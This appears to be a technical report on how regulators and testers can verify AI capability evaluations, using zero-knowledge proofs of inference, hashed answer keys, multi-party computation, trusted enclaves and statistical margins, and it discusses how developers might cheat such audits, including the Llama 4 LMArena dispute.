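The team used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound and zero-knowledge, but AI wrote the fast code that runs it, and nobody has proved that this code follows the protocol. A fault in the verifier could make the regulator accept a false claim. The regulator can guard against this with a second, slower verifier written in Lean, which has been proved to accept only what the soundness theorem covers. A fault in the prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak the laboratory's secrets, and the prover has no formal guarantee. The proof of zero knowledge also covers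 only requests proved one at a time, so a cautious laboratory could give up batching, which would make its proofs about six times slower.

Figures are also available for two other systems. Gailly and colleagues' DeepProve proves 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. DeepProve reaches 1,855 tokens a minute when the work is spread over several machines. Attestable, an Israeli company that launched in August 2026, has reported results for Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion parameters. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable's system accepts texts of up to 16,000 tokens, about sixteen times FlashProve's limit, and also relies on integer matrix multiplication. The company describes both restrictions as temporary and its measurements, made on one H100, as alpha results. For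 testing a secret model, the ability to handle longer texts may matter more than FlashProve's ability to handle a larger model, because few difficult tasks fit into 1,024 tokens.

### What one FlashProve proof covers

The figure of 110 tokens a second counts every token in the text, including those in the question. According to 智东西, each proof in the main test checks only one output token, the one immediately after the prompt. The proof covers the calculations on the whole text of up to 1,024 tokens and shows that the committed model gives this token the highest score.

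Proving only the first word of the model's answer is enough for a multiple-choice question if the model answers with a single letter and doesn't reason in writing first. It is not enough for a 300-word essay, because a biologist could have written the other 299 words.

The team also ran a test that checked every token of the reply, and found no measurable increase in proving time. This makes sense because the proof has to cover the calculations at all the earlier positions anyway. The speed was 39.1 checked reply tokens a second, which works out at about 360 reply tokens in each text. DeepProve's figures are for generated tokens, so 39.1 a second, or about 2,350 a minute, is the fairer comparison, though the models and machines are very different.

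### A budget for 1,000 questions

Suppose the test has 1,000 questions, each taking 1,024 tokens with its answer. The FlashProve figures give the following budget for one H100.

| Item | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | Once per model | 39 minutes |
| Proving | 42 batches of up to 24, at 223 seconds each | 2.6 GPU-hours |
| Proofs to send | 1,000 × 18.78 megabytes | 19 gigabytes |
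| Checking | 1,000 × 17 seconds | 4.7 hours |

Even at $10 an hour for the GPU, the proving would cost $26. A laboratory that avoided batches would need about 16 hours instead of 2.6. One check takes the regulator 21 seconds on a single thread and 17 seconds on 24, so running 24 checks at once, one per thread, would probably cut the time for all 1,000 from 4.7 hours to about 15 minutes. This assumes that the computer has enough memory and the checks don't slow each other down.

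The proof shows the regulator that the integer version of the committed model produced every token of the 1,000 answers. The regulator can then mark the answers itself. If the answers average 360 tokens, about 660 tokens are left for each question and any instructions.

The budget doesn't include hiding the answers. FlashProve's verifier needs the prompt and the reply, so a regulator who checks the proofs sees both. To hide the answers, the laboratory would have to put all 1,000 checks inside another proof, along with the marking and the comparison with 70. Each check takes an ordinary processor about 20 seconds, so even one would be a large computation to prove. A verifier designed for this purpose might reduce the cost, but the FlashProve figures aren't enough to estimate it.

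The budget also doesn't cover much reasoning. Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer a hard question. The answer depends on that reasoning, so the proof has to include it, and the text soon exceeds 1,024 tokens. A laboratory could test the model without written reasoning, but the model would probably score lower. The budget is also too small for a test in which the model gets several random attempts at each question.

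### Agents

The most worrying capabilities often involve agents, which are models that work on a task for hours with tools such as a command line or a web browser. One run may produce a transcript of a million tokens. If proving time grew only in proportion to the transcript's length, proving a million tokens would take about 2.5 hours on one H100. Proving 1,000 such runs would take about 2,500 GPU-hours, which a large laboratory could afford.

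The computation needed for a proof grows faster than the length of the transcript, because the model compares each token with earlier ones. In a standard transformer, a text 1,000 times as long needs about a million times as many comparisons. The laboratory can't avoid this by cutting the transcript into pieces of 1,024 tokens, because a command near the end may depend on a file that the agent read near the beginning. A proof about the last piece alone would describe a run in which the model never received the file.

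A long run can be proved in pieces if the agent itself works in pieces. Some agents write short notes, clear the transcript and start again from the notes. The laboratory could prove each stretch separately and show that the notes at the end of one are the same as those at the start of the next. Similarly, Anthropic imagines a developer proving that a model spent at least a million tokens on a software patch without finding a flaw. That work could be split into about 1,000 short searches, but they would all miss a flaw that can be seen only by reading several long files together.

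The proof of inference also doesn't cover the tools an agent uses. When an agent runs a program, the program's output goes into the transcript, and the proof treats it as part of the model's input. The proof shows how the model responded to that output, but not that the program produced it. If the program always gives the same result from the same files, the laboratory can prove the run in a zkVM, as with the Lean checker, or let the regulator repeat it.

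Web searches are much harder to check, because the regulator can't repeat a search and expect the same pages. The check has to rely on the web as an oracle, meaning an outside source of answers. A recording of the connection doesn't prove what a website sent, because both ends of an ordinary encrypted connection hold the same keys, so the laboratory could have written the page itself. The "search tool" could even be a biologist typing replies. The proof would still be valid, because the model would have produced all of its own tokens, but most of the knowledge would have come from the biologist. For such a test, the regulator should provide the tools, or at least a fixed and committed collection of pages to search.

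### Cheaper checks with a larger chance of error

FlashProve aims for 128-bit security, which means that cheating should take about 2¹²⁸ attempts' worth of work. A regulator that can punish cheating may accept a 99 per cent chance of catching it, which takes far less computation.

The laboratory can prove only some of the answers. The regulator chooses a random sample to be proved only after the laboratory has committed to all 1,000 transcripts in a Merkle tree. If the model got 600 questions right and the laboratory needs 700, it has to fake at least 100 answers, a tenth of the test. A random sample of 44 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one fake, for which the laboratory can't produce a valid proof. Proving 44 answers takes two batches, or about seven and a half minutes.

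Checking a sample works here because the laboratory would have to fake many answers to reach the threshold. If the model got 699 questions right, one fake answer would be enough to reach it, and a sample of 44 would miss that answer more than 95 per cent of the time. The regulator can choose a larger sample or require a margin above the threshold. It also has to treat a refusal to prove a chosen answer as a failure, and to see or otherwise verify the marks for the remaining answers, since checking the sample doesn't reveal errors in adding them up.

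The regulator can also check a sample of the steps in a single calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the prover records the intermediate values of a run and commits to them in a Merkle tree. The verifier asks the prover to open the values the model used to compute the output, and checks that step. It then picks one of those values and checks how it was computed from the previous layer, repeating this until it reaches the input. This reduced proving times from minutes to milliseconds for a small image classifier and for Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

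A cheat might change the answer by falsifying just one step near the end of the calculation, and a random path through millions of values will probably miss it. The method is more reliable against a company that has run a cheaper model in place of the committed one, because almost all the intermediate values will then differ. Repeated checks make detection more likely. The method is therefore better suited to finding a substituted model in a busy service than to checking one announcement by a laboratory with a strong motive to cheat. Opening parts of the calculation can also reveal some weights and intermediate values, so a laboratory with secret weights would have to limit how many checks it answers or hide the opened values with further proofs.

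Full hash-based proof systems like FlashProve also open random parts of a Merkle tree, but the prover first encodes its data with a lot of redundancy. A single false value then spreads through much of the encoding, so a few random checks will find it. Much of the extra work goes into this protection.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes checks built on methods for running a model on data that the server can't read. One of its two protocols was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on a single pass through Llama-2-7B. That protocol resists many attacks but doesn't give the same guarantee as a zero-knowledge proof. Trusted hardware also has low overhead, but the regulator has to trust the manufacturer.

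### The tested model and the served model

If the laboratory later releases its model to customers, they and the regulator may want to know whether it is the model that was tested. South and colleagues include a commitment to the model's weights with both the test score and the proof for any later reply. If the commitments match, the same weights produced the score and the reply.

*AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes this as one of the most practical uses of verification, because it seems possible with current methods and companies have their own reasons to want it. A proof can reveal that an intruder or a disloyal employee tampered with a model. Constantin (2026) mentions in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that outside evaluators could also confirm that they are testing the model the company serves.

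The company can send its reply at once and the proof later, which South and colleagues call "predict, then prove". FlashProve works this way too. But a customer may act on a false reply before noticing that the proof hasn't arrived.

Proving a reply takes about 72 times as much computing as producing it, so a company won't prove every reply, but it can prove those that customers choose at random. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add roughly 7 per cent to the computing bill. If the company secretly used a cheaper model for 5 per cent of replies, 100 random challenges would have a 99.4 per cent chance of catching at least one of them. The company must not know in advance which replies it will have to prove, or it will use the right model only for those.

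Differences in arithmetic make this check harder in practice. If the company serves a floating-point model but generates proofs for an integer version, an honest reply may fail because the two versions can give different outputs. The company could serve the integer version instead, or both sides could allow small differences in the scores, though that would also give a dishonest company some room to cheat.

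Even a perfect match covers only the weights. The laboratory could test a model without its safety instructions, then serve the same weights with those instructions, an output filter and fewer tools. Customers would then get a less capable system than the one tested, or a more capable one if the laboratory applied these restrictions only during the test. The regulator can ask the laboratory to commit to the instructions and settings as well. Retraining is easier to detect because it changes the commitment. But companies update their models often, and after each update the old score no longer applies to the model in use.

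## What if the test questions must stay secret too?

A zero-knowledge proof hides the laboratory's secrets from the tester, but the laboratory still sees the test questions because it has to run its model on them to produce the proof. If the tester ran the model instead, they would need the weights. Two-sided secrecy means that the tester never sees the model and the laboratory never sees the questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing of commercial models needs both kinds of protection, and that existing methods are particularly poor at protecting the tester.

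### Why testers hide their questions

Published questions tend to end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of the 31 models they examined. *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai legal test, cites GSM1k, a private remake of a public arithmetic test. Several families of models did up to 13 per cent worse on GSM1k than on the public test.

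Questions can also leak through other people's publications. In an example from *Glasseek* (2026), a search agent working on a test question found a research paper that discussed the question and gave its answer.

A tester who publishes nothing still has to send the questions to whoever runs the model. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, keeps its questions private and, where companies offer such terms, asks them to agree not to store the questions or train on them. A company that intends to keep this promise could still accidentally train on an old log, and the tester has no way to check.

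If a developer commits to its weights before seeing the questions, it can't train the current model on them, but it could still use them to train its next model. The tester would therefore have to write a new test each time, which is expensive if the questions have to come from virologists.

On some subjects, the answers are also dangerous. Bricman (2023) points out in *Hashmarks* that publishing an ordinary test on bioterrorism with its answer key would give terrorists answers to their common questions.

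### Hashed answer keys

Bricman's proposal hides the answers but not the questions. He had subjects such as bioterrorism and cyberwarfare in mind, and borrowed the idea from websites, which store hashes of their users' passwords instead of the passwords. It works like this:

1. Each expert writes questions with short, exact answers and hashes each answer, using the question as the salt.
2. The experts send their questions and hashes to an auditor, who passes each expert the other experts' questions without the hashes.
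3. The experts answer the questions they can, hash those answers in the same way and return the hashes.
4. The auditor throws out any question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes disagree.
5. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with the hashes of the agreed answers.

A laboratory can now run its model on the questions, hash the model's answers and count the matches. It doesn't have to show anyone the model, and not even the auditor sees an answer in plain text.

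The salt gives much less protection here than in an ordinary commitment, because it must be public so that everyone can test an answer. It stops an attacker from using one precomputed table of hashes for every question, but the attacker can still try answers one by one.

Bricman therefore uses a deliberately slow hash function, set so that each guess takes a processor core about a minute. The delay is a nuisance for the laboratory but a serious obstacle to someone trying every possible string of letters. But if the answer is one of 10,000 common chemicals, one core can try them all in a week, and 100 cores can do so in 100 minutes. One core can find a yes-or-no answer in two minutes at most. An attacker can also ask a language model for the 100 most likely answers and try those first.

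Bricman replies that someone who can narrow the answer down that far already has part of the knowledge, and that the aim is only to make guessing less attractive than other ways of finding out. This is reasonable for trivia, but less reassuring when several plausible answers are circulating and the attacker mainly needs to know which is right, because the hash confirms it. Publishing only a way to check the total score wouldn't solve this, because an attacker could change one answer and see whether the total went down.

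Comparing hashes also rejects correct answers that are written differently from the expected one. "Sodium chloride", "sodium chloride." and "NaCl" have unrelated hashes. Bricman suggests asking for a chemical's standard name or its SMILES code, a way of writing molecules as text, but SMILES allows both CCO and OCC for ethanol, so the experts still have to specify the exact form. Hashes can't grade questions that need an explanation, a plan or a diagnosis of a failed experiment, though such questions may better indicate whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

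Because the questions are public, the laboratory can have its own experts answer them and train the model on the results. The questions may also draw attention to dangerous subjects. Bricman cites an article about an al-Qaeda hard drive, reporting that the group took up biological weapons only after its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. He suggests adding many harmless questions as decoys, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only a tenth of the questions matter, a model could get all of those wrong and still score 90 per cent.

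Finally, the laboratory marks its own test and can lie about the result. Bricman hoped that zk-SNARKs would one day fix this. Proofs of inference now exist, but a proof of the score would also have to cover the hash, which is slow in order to protect the answers. Hashing each answer takes a minute even without a proof, so proving the score would take a lot of computation.

### Joint computation on encrypted inputs

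Secure multi-party computation lets the two sides run the model together without either seeing the other's data. A common method splits every number into two shares that look random. Suppose arithmetic wraps around at 101, so 108 counts as 7. To share a weight of 7, the laboratory keeps a random number, say 60, and sends the tester 48, because 60 + 48 = 108. The tester learns nothing from the 48, since any weight could have produced it. The tester splits a number from its question, say 6, in the same way.

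To add two shared numbers, each side simply adds its own shares. Multiplication needs some preparation. The two sides start with shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c, none of which either side knows. Suppose a is 20 and b is 50, so c is 1,000, which wraps around to 91. The two sides combine their shares to reveal only these differences:

d = 7 − 20 = −13, which becomes 88

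e = 6 − 50 = −44, which becomes 57

The differences give nothing away because a and b are random. The product of the two secret numbers is

7 × 6 = c + d·b + e·a + d·e

The right-hand side is 91 + 4,400 + 1,140 + 5,016 = 10,647, which wraps around to 42. Both sides know d and e, so each can compute its own share of this sum without learning a, b or c. After the last step of the test, they combine only their shares of the score.

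Homomorphic encryption is an alternative. The tester encrypts its question, the laboratory does the model's arithmetic on the encrypted numbers, and the tester decrypts the answer. This takes fewer messages, but each encrypted number is much larger than the original and takes far more computation to multiply.

A language model with 7 billion parameters does roughly 7 billion multiplications for each token. Comparisons and exponentials are a bigger problem than these multiplications, which the two sides can handle a whole matrix at a time. They are quick on ordinary numbers but take many exchanges of messages when neither side can see the number. Each layer also has to wait for the one before it, and each new token for the previous token. If a model has 32 layers, with 50 exchanges per layer and 20 milliseconds per exchange, the two sides spend 32 seconds per token just waiting for messages.

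PUMA, a 2023 system that divides the work among three servers, took about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a 400-token answer takes about 33 hours. Newer systems are faster, but this method is still poorly suited to long tests of large models.

The simplest protocols also assume that both sides follow the rules. A laboratory that wanted a low score could enter the weights of a weaker model. To prevent this, the protocol must also check that the weights match the laboratory's commitment, which takes more computation. However, neither side has to trust a chip maker or the owner of a data centre.

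### Trusted hardware and remote attestation

With trusted hardware, the model runs at nearly its normal speed, on ordinary numbers, inside the processor's sealed area, or enclave. Both sides send their secrets there. They first need to know that the enclave is genuine and which program it is running, and they find out through remote attestation. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in detail. In outline:

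1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, from the firmware up to the test program. It also creates a fresh pair of encryption keys.
3. The tester sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the hashes and the new public key.
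4. The tester checks the signature and the random number, which shows that the report isn't an old one. It then compares the hashes with those it gets by building the published source code itself.
5. If everything matches, the tester encrypts its questions so that only this enclave can read them. The laboratory makes the same checks and sends its weights.
6. The program runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

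The chip encrypts the enclave's memory throughout, so someone who controls the computer's operating system sees only scrambled data. The signed report can also include hashes of the weights, the questions and the result. With these hashes, the report serves the same purpose as a proof of inference and takes far less computation, provided the hardware is sound.

Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. A tester's marking program could copy the weights into its results, and the laboratory's program could send the questions out over the network. Each side therefore has to approve the other's code, but that code may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, while a tool confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list. Adding two tables of numbers, for example, can't send anything out of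 the enclave.

### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPU. They ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 500 prompts from each of three public tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. The enclave publishes a signed record that ties hashes of the model and the test to the score. When the company later serves the model from another enclave, users can check that they are using the model that got that score.

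| | Enclave | Same processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens a second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General knowledge score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave made the model only 10 per cent slower. Most of the delay came from running it without a GPU. Generating 1,000 answers of 400 tokens would take 60 hours in the enclave and 33 minutes on the GPU. The paper's headline cost, 21.7 times that of a GPU, is for the ordinary processor without an enclave. At the paper's prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU, but still only $23 for the 1,000 answers.

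Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the weights to four bits each because memory was limited, which probably explains part of the lower score. Their design lets an enclave do the compression and certify that the compressed model came from the original, but this doesn't show that the two are equally capable.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

Enclaves that include a GPU remove most of this overhead. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. The pilot ran on an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud. Neither side risked a real secret, because GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's private models and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions.

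The whole process took 28 minutes, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time writing, reviewing and approving the code. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out, but it didn't hide the model's architecture, and it used only five rows of data, which is too few to test speed.

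The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. Google DeepMind announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) that outsiders had tested its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model on confidential prompts. One tester was AVERI, an institute for AI verification, which used prompts on weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. These prompts had never been given to any model and came from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran a second test with its own prompts, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

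The announcement says that Google could not see the prompts, but believing this requires more trust in Google than the term "double-blind" suggests. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave keeps its contents secret unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together to break it. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report, and outsiders couldn't rebuild the underlying system software to compare the hashes. Some of Google's code for running the model was also proprietary, and the team found it too much work to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could neither inspect all of that code nor restrict it to the agreed list.

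The set-up is still a good defence against accidents, such as a prompt ending up in a log and then in a training set. It would do less to stop a company determined to read the questions. An independent cloud provider would improve it considerably, and so would code that the tester can inspect.

Larger models need several GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that enclaves couldn't span multiple GPUs, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that also encrypt the links between GPUs. The 2024 pilot's report warns that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal something about a secret model's design.

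### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could break the main enclaves on the market. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes one attack as cheap and simple, although the attacker also needs control of the operating system. SecurityWeek reports that it works against recent Intel and AMD products and breaks the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs. Besides reading secrets, a laboratory that obtained the signing keys could sign a report for a test that never took place, and the tester would have no way to tell.

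Intel and AMD reply that their products were never meant to resist physical attacks. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) defends this position by arguing that customers trust the cloud company not to tamper with the machine physically, even though they don't trust the software it runs. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds that guarded data centres are safer because outsiders can't reach the machines, but that a real fix requires changes to the processor. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a further signed statement showing that the enclave is in a particular provider's data centre, so that an attacker can't pass off a machine kept elsewhere as one of the provider's.

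These replies are convincing if the host has no stake in the test, but they don't help a tester whose questions are on a machine in the laboratory's own building.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that software alone, without physical access, can extract the secrets behind attestation from one generation of AMD server chips. Ordinary mistakes may be a bigger danger. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) reviews recent break-ins at companies that run AI models in enclaves. At one, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At another, the attacker used a flaw in the software inside the enclave. Four volunteer reviews, one of them Miller's own, had missed a weakness in a third company's encryption, so a tester who relies on published source code needs someone to read it very carefully.

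Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from different manufacturers. A forger would then have to break all of them to fake the score. But each enclave would hold the weights and the questions, so breaking any one of them would be enough to steal both.

### Comparing the three methods

| | Hashed answer key | Joint computation | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be trusted | The experts who wrote the key, and the laboratory to report its score | Nobody, if the protocol resists cheating and, with several servers, they don't conspire | The chip maker, the machine's host and whoever checked the code |
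| What leaks | All the questions, and any answer that someone can guess | The agreed result, and usually the model's architecture and the length of the texts | The agreed result, or everything if the enclave fails |
| Feasible model size | Any, because the laboratory runs the model normally | A few billion parameters, slowly | Commercial models on one GPU, and larger ones on newer systems |

For the laboratory with the pathogen test, trusted hardware is the only one of the three options that can keep both the questions and a large model secret with a practical amount of computation. The two sides should use a machine that neither owns and agree that only the final score will leave the enclave. If a leak would seriously harm the tester, the tester can risk only some of its questions and keep the rest in reserve.

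## Does a valid proof show that the model has the capability?

A valid proof can show that a committed model got 990 of 1,000 questions right, but it doesn't show that the model gets about 99 per cent of such questions right in general. The proof covers a fixed list of questions, while the regulator cares about the questions on pathogens that somebody may ask next year. South and colleagues prove scores on public test sets, and a developer that had trained its model on those sets could get a valid proof of a misleading score.

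NIST's *New Report* on the statistics of AI testing, from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because an estimate of generalized accuracy has to account for chance in which questions were chosen for the test.

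A model's certified score can be much higher than its score on new questions if the developer knows the audit questions in advance. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a model could pass a cryptographic audit with over 99 per cent accuracy and score under 30 per cent on fresh samples from the same source. Those figures are for decision trees, a simple kind of model, and the gap was smaller in a test on neural networks (89 against 70 per cent). They judged six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable. The cryptography works as designed, but it certifies only the score on the audit questions.

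### Commit to the model, then draw the questions

Luck and colleagues propose a stronger definition of a secure audit. Ordinary soundness covers only a statement about a particular set of questions. Their definition refers instead to the model's true accuracy, the share of questions it would get right across the whole population from which the auditor draws. The audit must be binding and zero-knowledge, as before, and meet two further conditions:

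- Completeness: a model whose true accuracy reaches the target passes, except with a small probability.
- Relaxed soundness: a model whose true accuracy is below a slightly lower limit fails, except with a small probability.

The lower limit is needed because no test of reasonable length can reliably distinguish a true accuracy of 75.0 per cent from one of 74.9 per cent.

The protocol that meets these conditions is short:

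1. The laboratory commits to the weights.
2. The auditor draws questions at random from the population and sends them to the laboratory.
3. The laboratory proves in zero knowledge that the committed model reaches the pass mark on those questions.

A laboratory with a bad model can now pass only if the questions drawn happen to suit it, and the auditor can calculate how likely that is. The formal argument uses rewinding again. An extractor recovers the weights from a successful prover, rewinds the prover to the moment after the commitment, and sends it new questions. If the extractor recovers the same weights and they pass the new test too, they are very probably good enough. If it recovers different weights, the laboratory has opened one commitment to two models, which the commitment's binding property rules out.

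The questions have to be independent of the model, so even a partial leak matters. If 100 of the 1,000 questions leak, a model with a true accuracy of 70 per cent can score 73 per cent.

The laboratory may also worry that the regulator will pick unusually hard questions. To prevent this, the regulator can commit to a large reserve of questions and to a random number. The laboratory replies with its own random number, the regulator opens its commitment, and a hash of both numbers selects the questions. Neither side can steer the selection, because each must choose its number before it sees the other's.

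Luck and colleagues credit an earlier scheme by Daniel Kang and others with putting the steps in the right order. In that scheme, a company that sells access to a model commits to the model, its customer commits to a test set, and both deposit money. The customer then reveals the test, and the company loses its deposit unless it proves that the committed model reaches the promised accuracy. A company that stops responding after it sees the questions therefore loses its deposit too.

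The main drawback is that the auditor can't safely reuse the questions, so a reserve of 50,000 is enough for only 50 tests of 1,000 questions each. Luck and colleagues list three ways round this: collecting new questions regularly, hiding them with secure multi-party computation, or auditing the model continuously on its users' queries. NIST is trying central storage in a programme announced in July 2026, which tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Outside researchers can contribute data sets and receive a comparison of leading models in return.

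Even with fresh questions, the result applies only to the population they came from. If ten virologists wrote the reserve, it applies to questions of the kind those ten people write. The model may do worse in practical work. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on draft NIST guidance, draws on over 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models. It describes its findings as preliminary but in line with reports from the field that AI agents do worse in real use than their benchmark scores suggest.

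### How many questions are enough?

A result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple margin of error. If the auditor draws n questions independently, the chance that the score exceeds the true accuracy by δ or more is at most

e^(−2nδ²)

Setting this to 1 per cent gives δ = √(ln 100 / (2n)), which is 0.048 for 1,000 questions. To support the claim that its true accuracy is at least 75 per cent, the model therefore has to score at least 79.8 per cent. The laboratory's range proof should show that the hidden number of right answers is at least 798, rather than 750.

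| Fresh questions | Margin at 99 per cent confidence | Right answers needed to claim at least 75 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.2 points | 91 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 points | 798 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 points | 7,652 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. At the FlashProve speeds given earlier, proving 10,000 answers would take about 26 GPU-hours, so writing the questions would probably cost far more.

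Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound because it holds for any true accuracy and any marking scheme that gives between zero and one mark per question. If every answer is marked right or wrong, an exact calculation lowers the score needed on 1,000 questions to about 78 per cent.

A strict pass mark can reject true claims from honest laboratories. A model with a true accuracy of 78 per cent meets the claim of "at least 75", but it has only about a 9 per cent chance of getting 798 questions right. Luck and colleagues therefore set the pass mark between two limits. With 10,000 questions and a pass mark of 77 per cent, a model whose true accuracy is at least 79 per cent will pass and one below 75 per cent will fail, each with a chance of error below one in 1,000. Models between those limits may pass or fail.

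"99 per cent confidence" means that a model whose true accuracy is below 75 per cent will pass at most one test in 100. It doesn't mean that a model that has passed is 99 per cent likely to be good enough. That probability also depends on how many bad models take the test. The sample is by far the weaker part of the evidence, since the chance of forging a cryptographic proof may be one in 2¹²⁸. With the same margin of 4.8 points, the auditor would need about 19,000 questions to make a lucky draw equally unlikely, and few regulators would want to pay for that.

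The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If the test has ten questions on each of 100 research papers, and the model gets all ten right when it understands the paper and all ten wrong when it doesn't, the 1,000 questions give no more information than 100 independent ones. The margin is then 15 points instead of 5.

Asking each question several times reduces only some of the uncertainty. NIST's statisticians compared two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83 per cent. On the set about simple tables of data, the models were fairly consistent when a question was repeated, but their results varied more from question to question. On the set about whether arguments were logically valid, the pattern was reversed. An auditor would therefore learn more from repeated attempts on the logic problems and from new questions on the tables.

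### Reporting the best of many runs

Suppose a laboratory has 20 variants of a model, all with a true accuracy of 50 per cent, and tests each one on 200 questions. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, so it will overstate that variant's accuracy by about 6.6 points. The laboratory can publish this score with a valid proof, because the variant did get those answers right.

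The figure of 6.6 points is too high for most real cases. Variants of one model tend to miss the same questions, so their scores are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected gain falls to 4.7 points, and with a correlation of 0.9 it falls to 2.1. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates that testing 27 related variants requires the same correction as testing between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the 27 are.

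That similarity is hard to measure. In one family of small models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 across all the questions but only 0.46 for the overall score, so an auditor who used the first figure would correct far too little. The overall score gave equal weight to a test of 14,042 questions and one of 1,319. The smaller test caused about 91 per cent of the chance variation in the score, and the models agreed much less on it than on the larger one.

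If the auditor knows how many runs the laboratory made, the simplest correction is to divide the permitted chance of error by that number. With 1,000 questions, the margin rises from 4.8 points for one run to 6.2 for 20 runs and 7.6 for 1,000 runs. The correction is valid however similar the variants are. A regulator can therefore allow a lot of experimenting as long as it can count the runs, for example from a complete committed run log.

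For public leaderboards, people outside the company usually don't know how many variants it tried. Yang and Chen instead calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tried without undermining its claim. Their method might show that one model's lead over another holds up if its developer tried no more than 17 variants with a correlation of at least 0.56, but not if it tried 27. Of the 394 claims they examined that one model beat the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 had no statistical support even assuming no hidden variants. Having too few questions was a bigger problem on that leaderboard than developers secretly selecting their best variant.

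A fresh test removes the bias without any correction. The laboratory can try 1,000 variants in private, but it must commit to one before it receives the new questions, so luck on the old questions doesn't help the variant it chose. The regulator then only has to count the official tests, to stop the laboratory from taking many and reporting one pass.

### The leaderboard disputes of 2025

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. It turns the votes into Elo-like ratings. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, the model later used to test FlashProve, and advertised an LMArena rating of 1417. The announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, credits this rating to "an experimental chat version". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the rating was just below that of Google's Gemini 2.5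 Pro, and that testers then noticed that the model on LMArena wasn't the one Meta had released.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). When LMArena rated the released version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Tech Edition, *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*). Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't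 tell a researcher like me what to do*).

With a published hash of the tested weights, anyone could have hashed the released weights and seen immediately that the model had been switched. The hash would not have shown whether the votes reflected the model's ability or voters' taste for long answers and emoticons. Readers could have drawn the wrong conclusion even from a valid proof that the experimental model had scored 1417.

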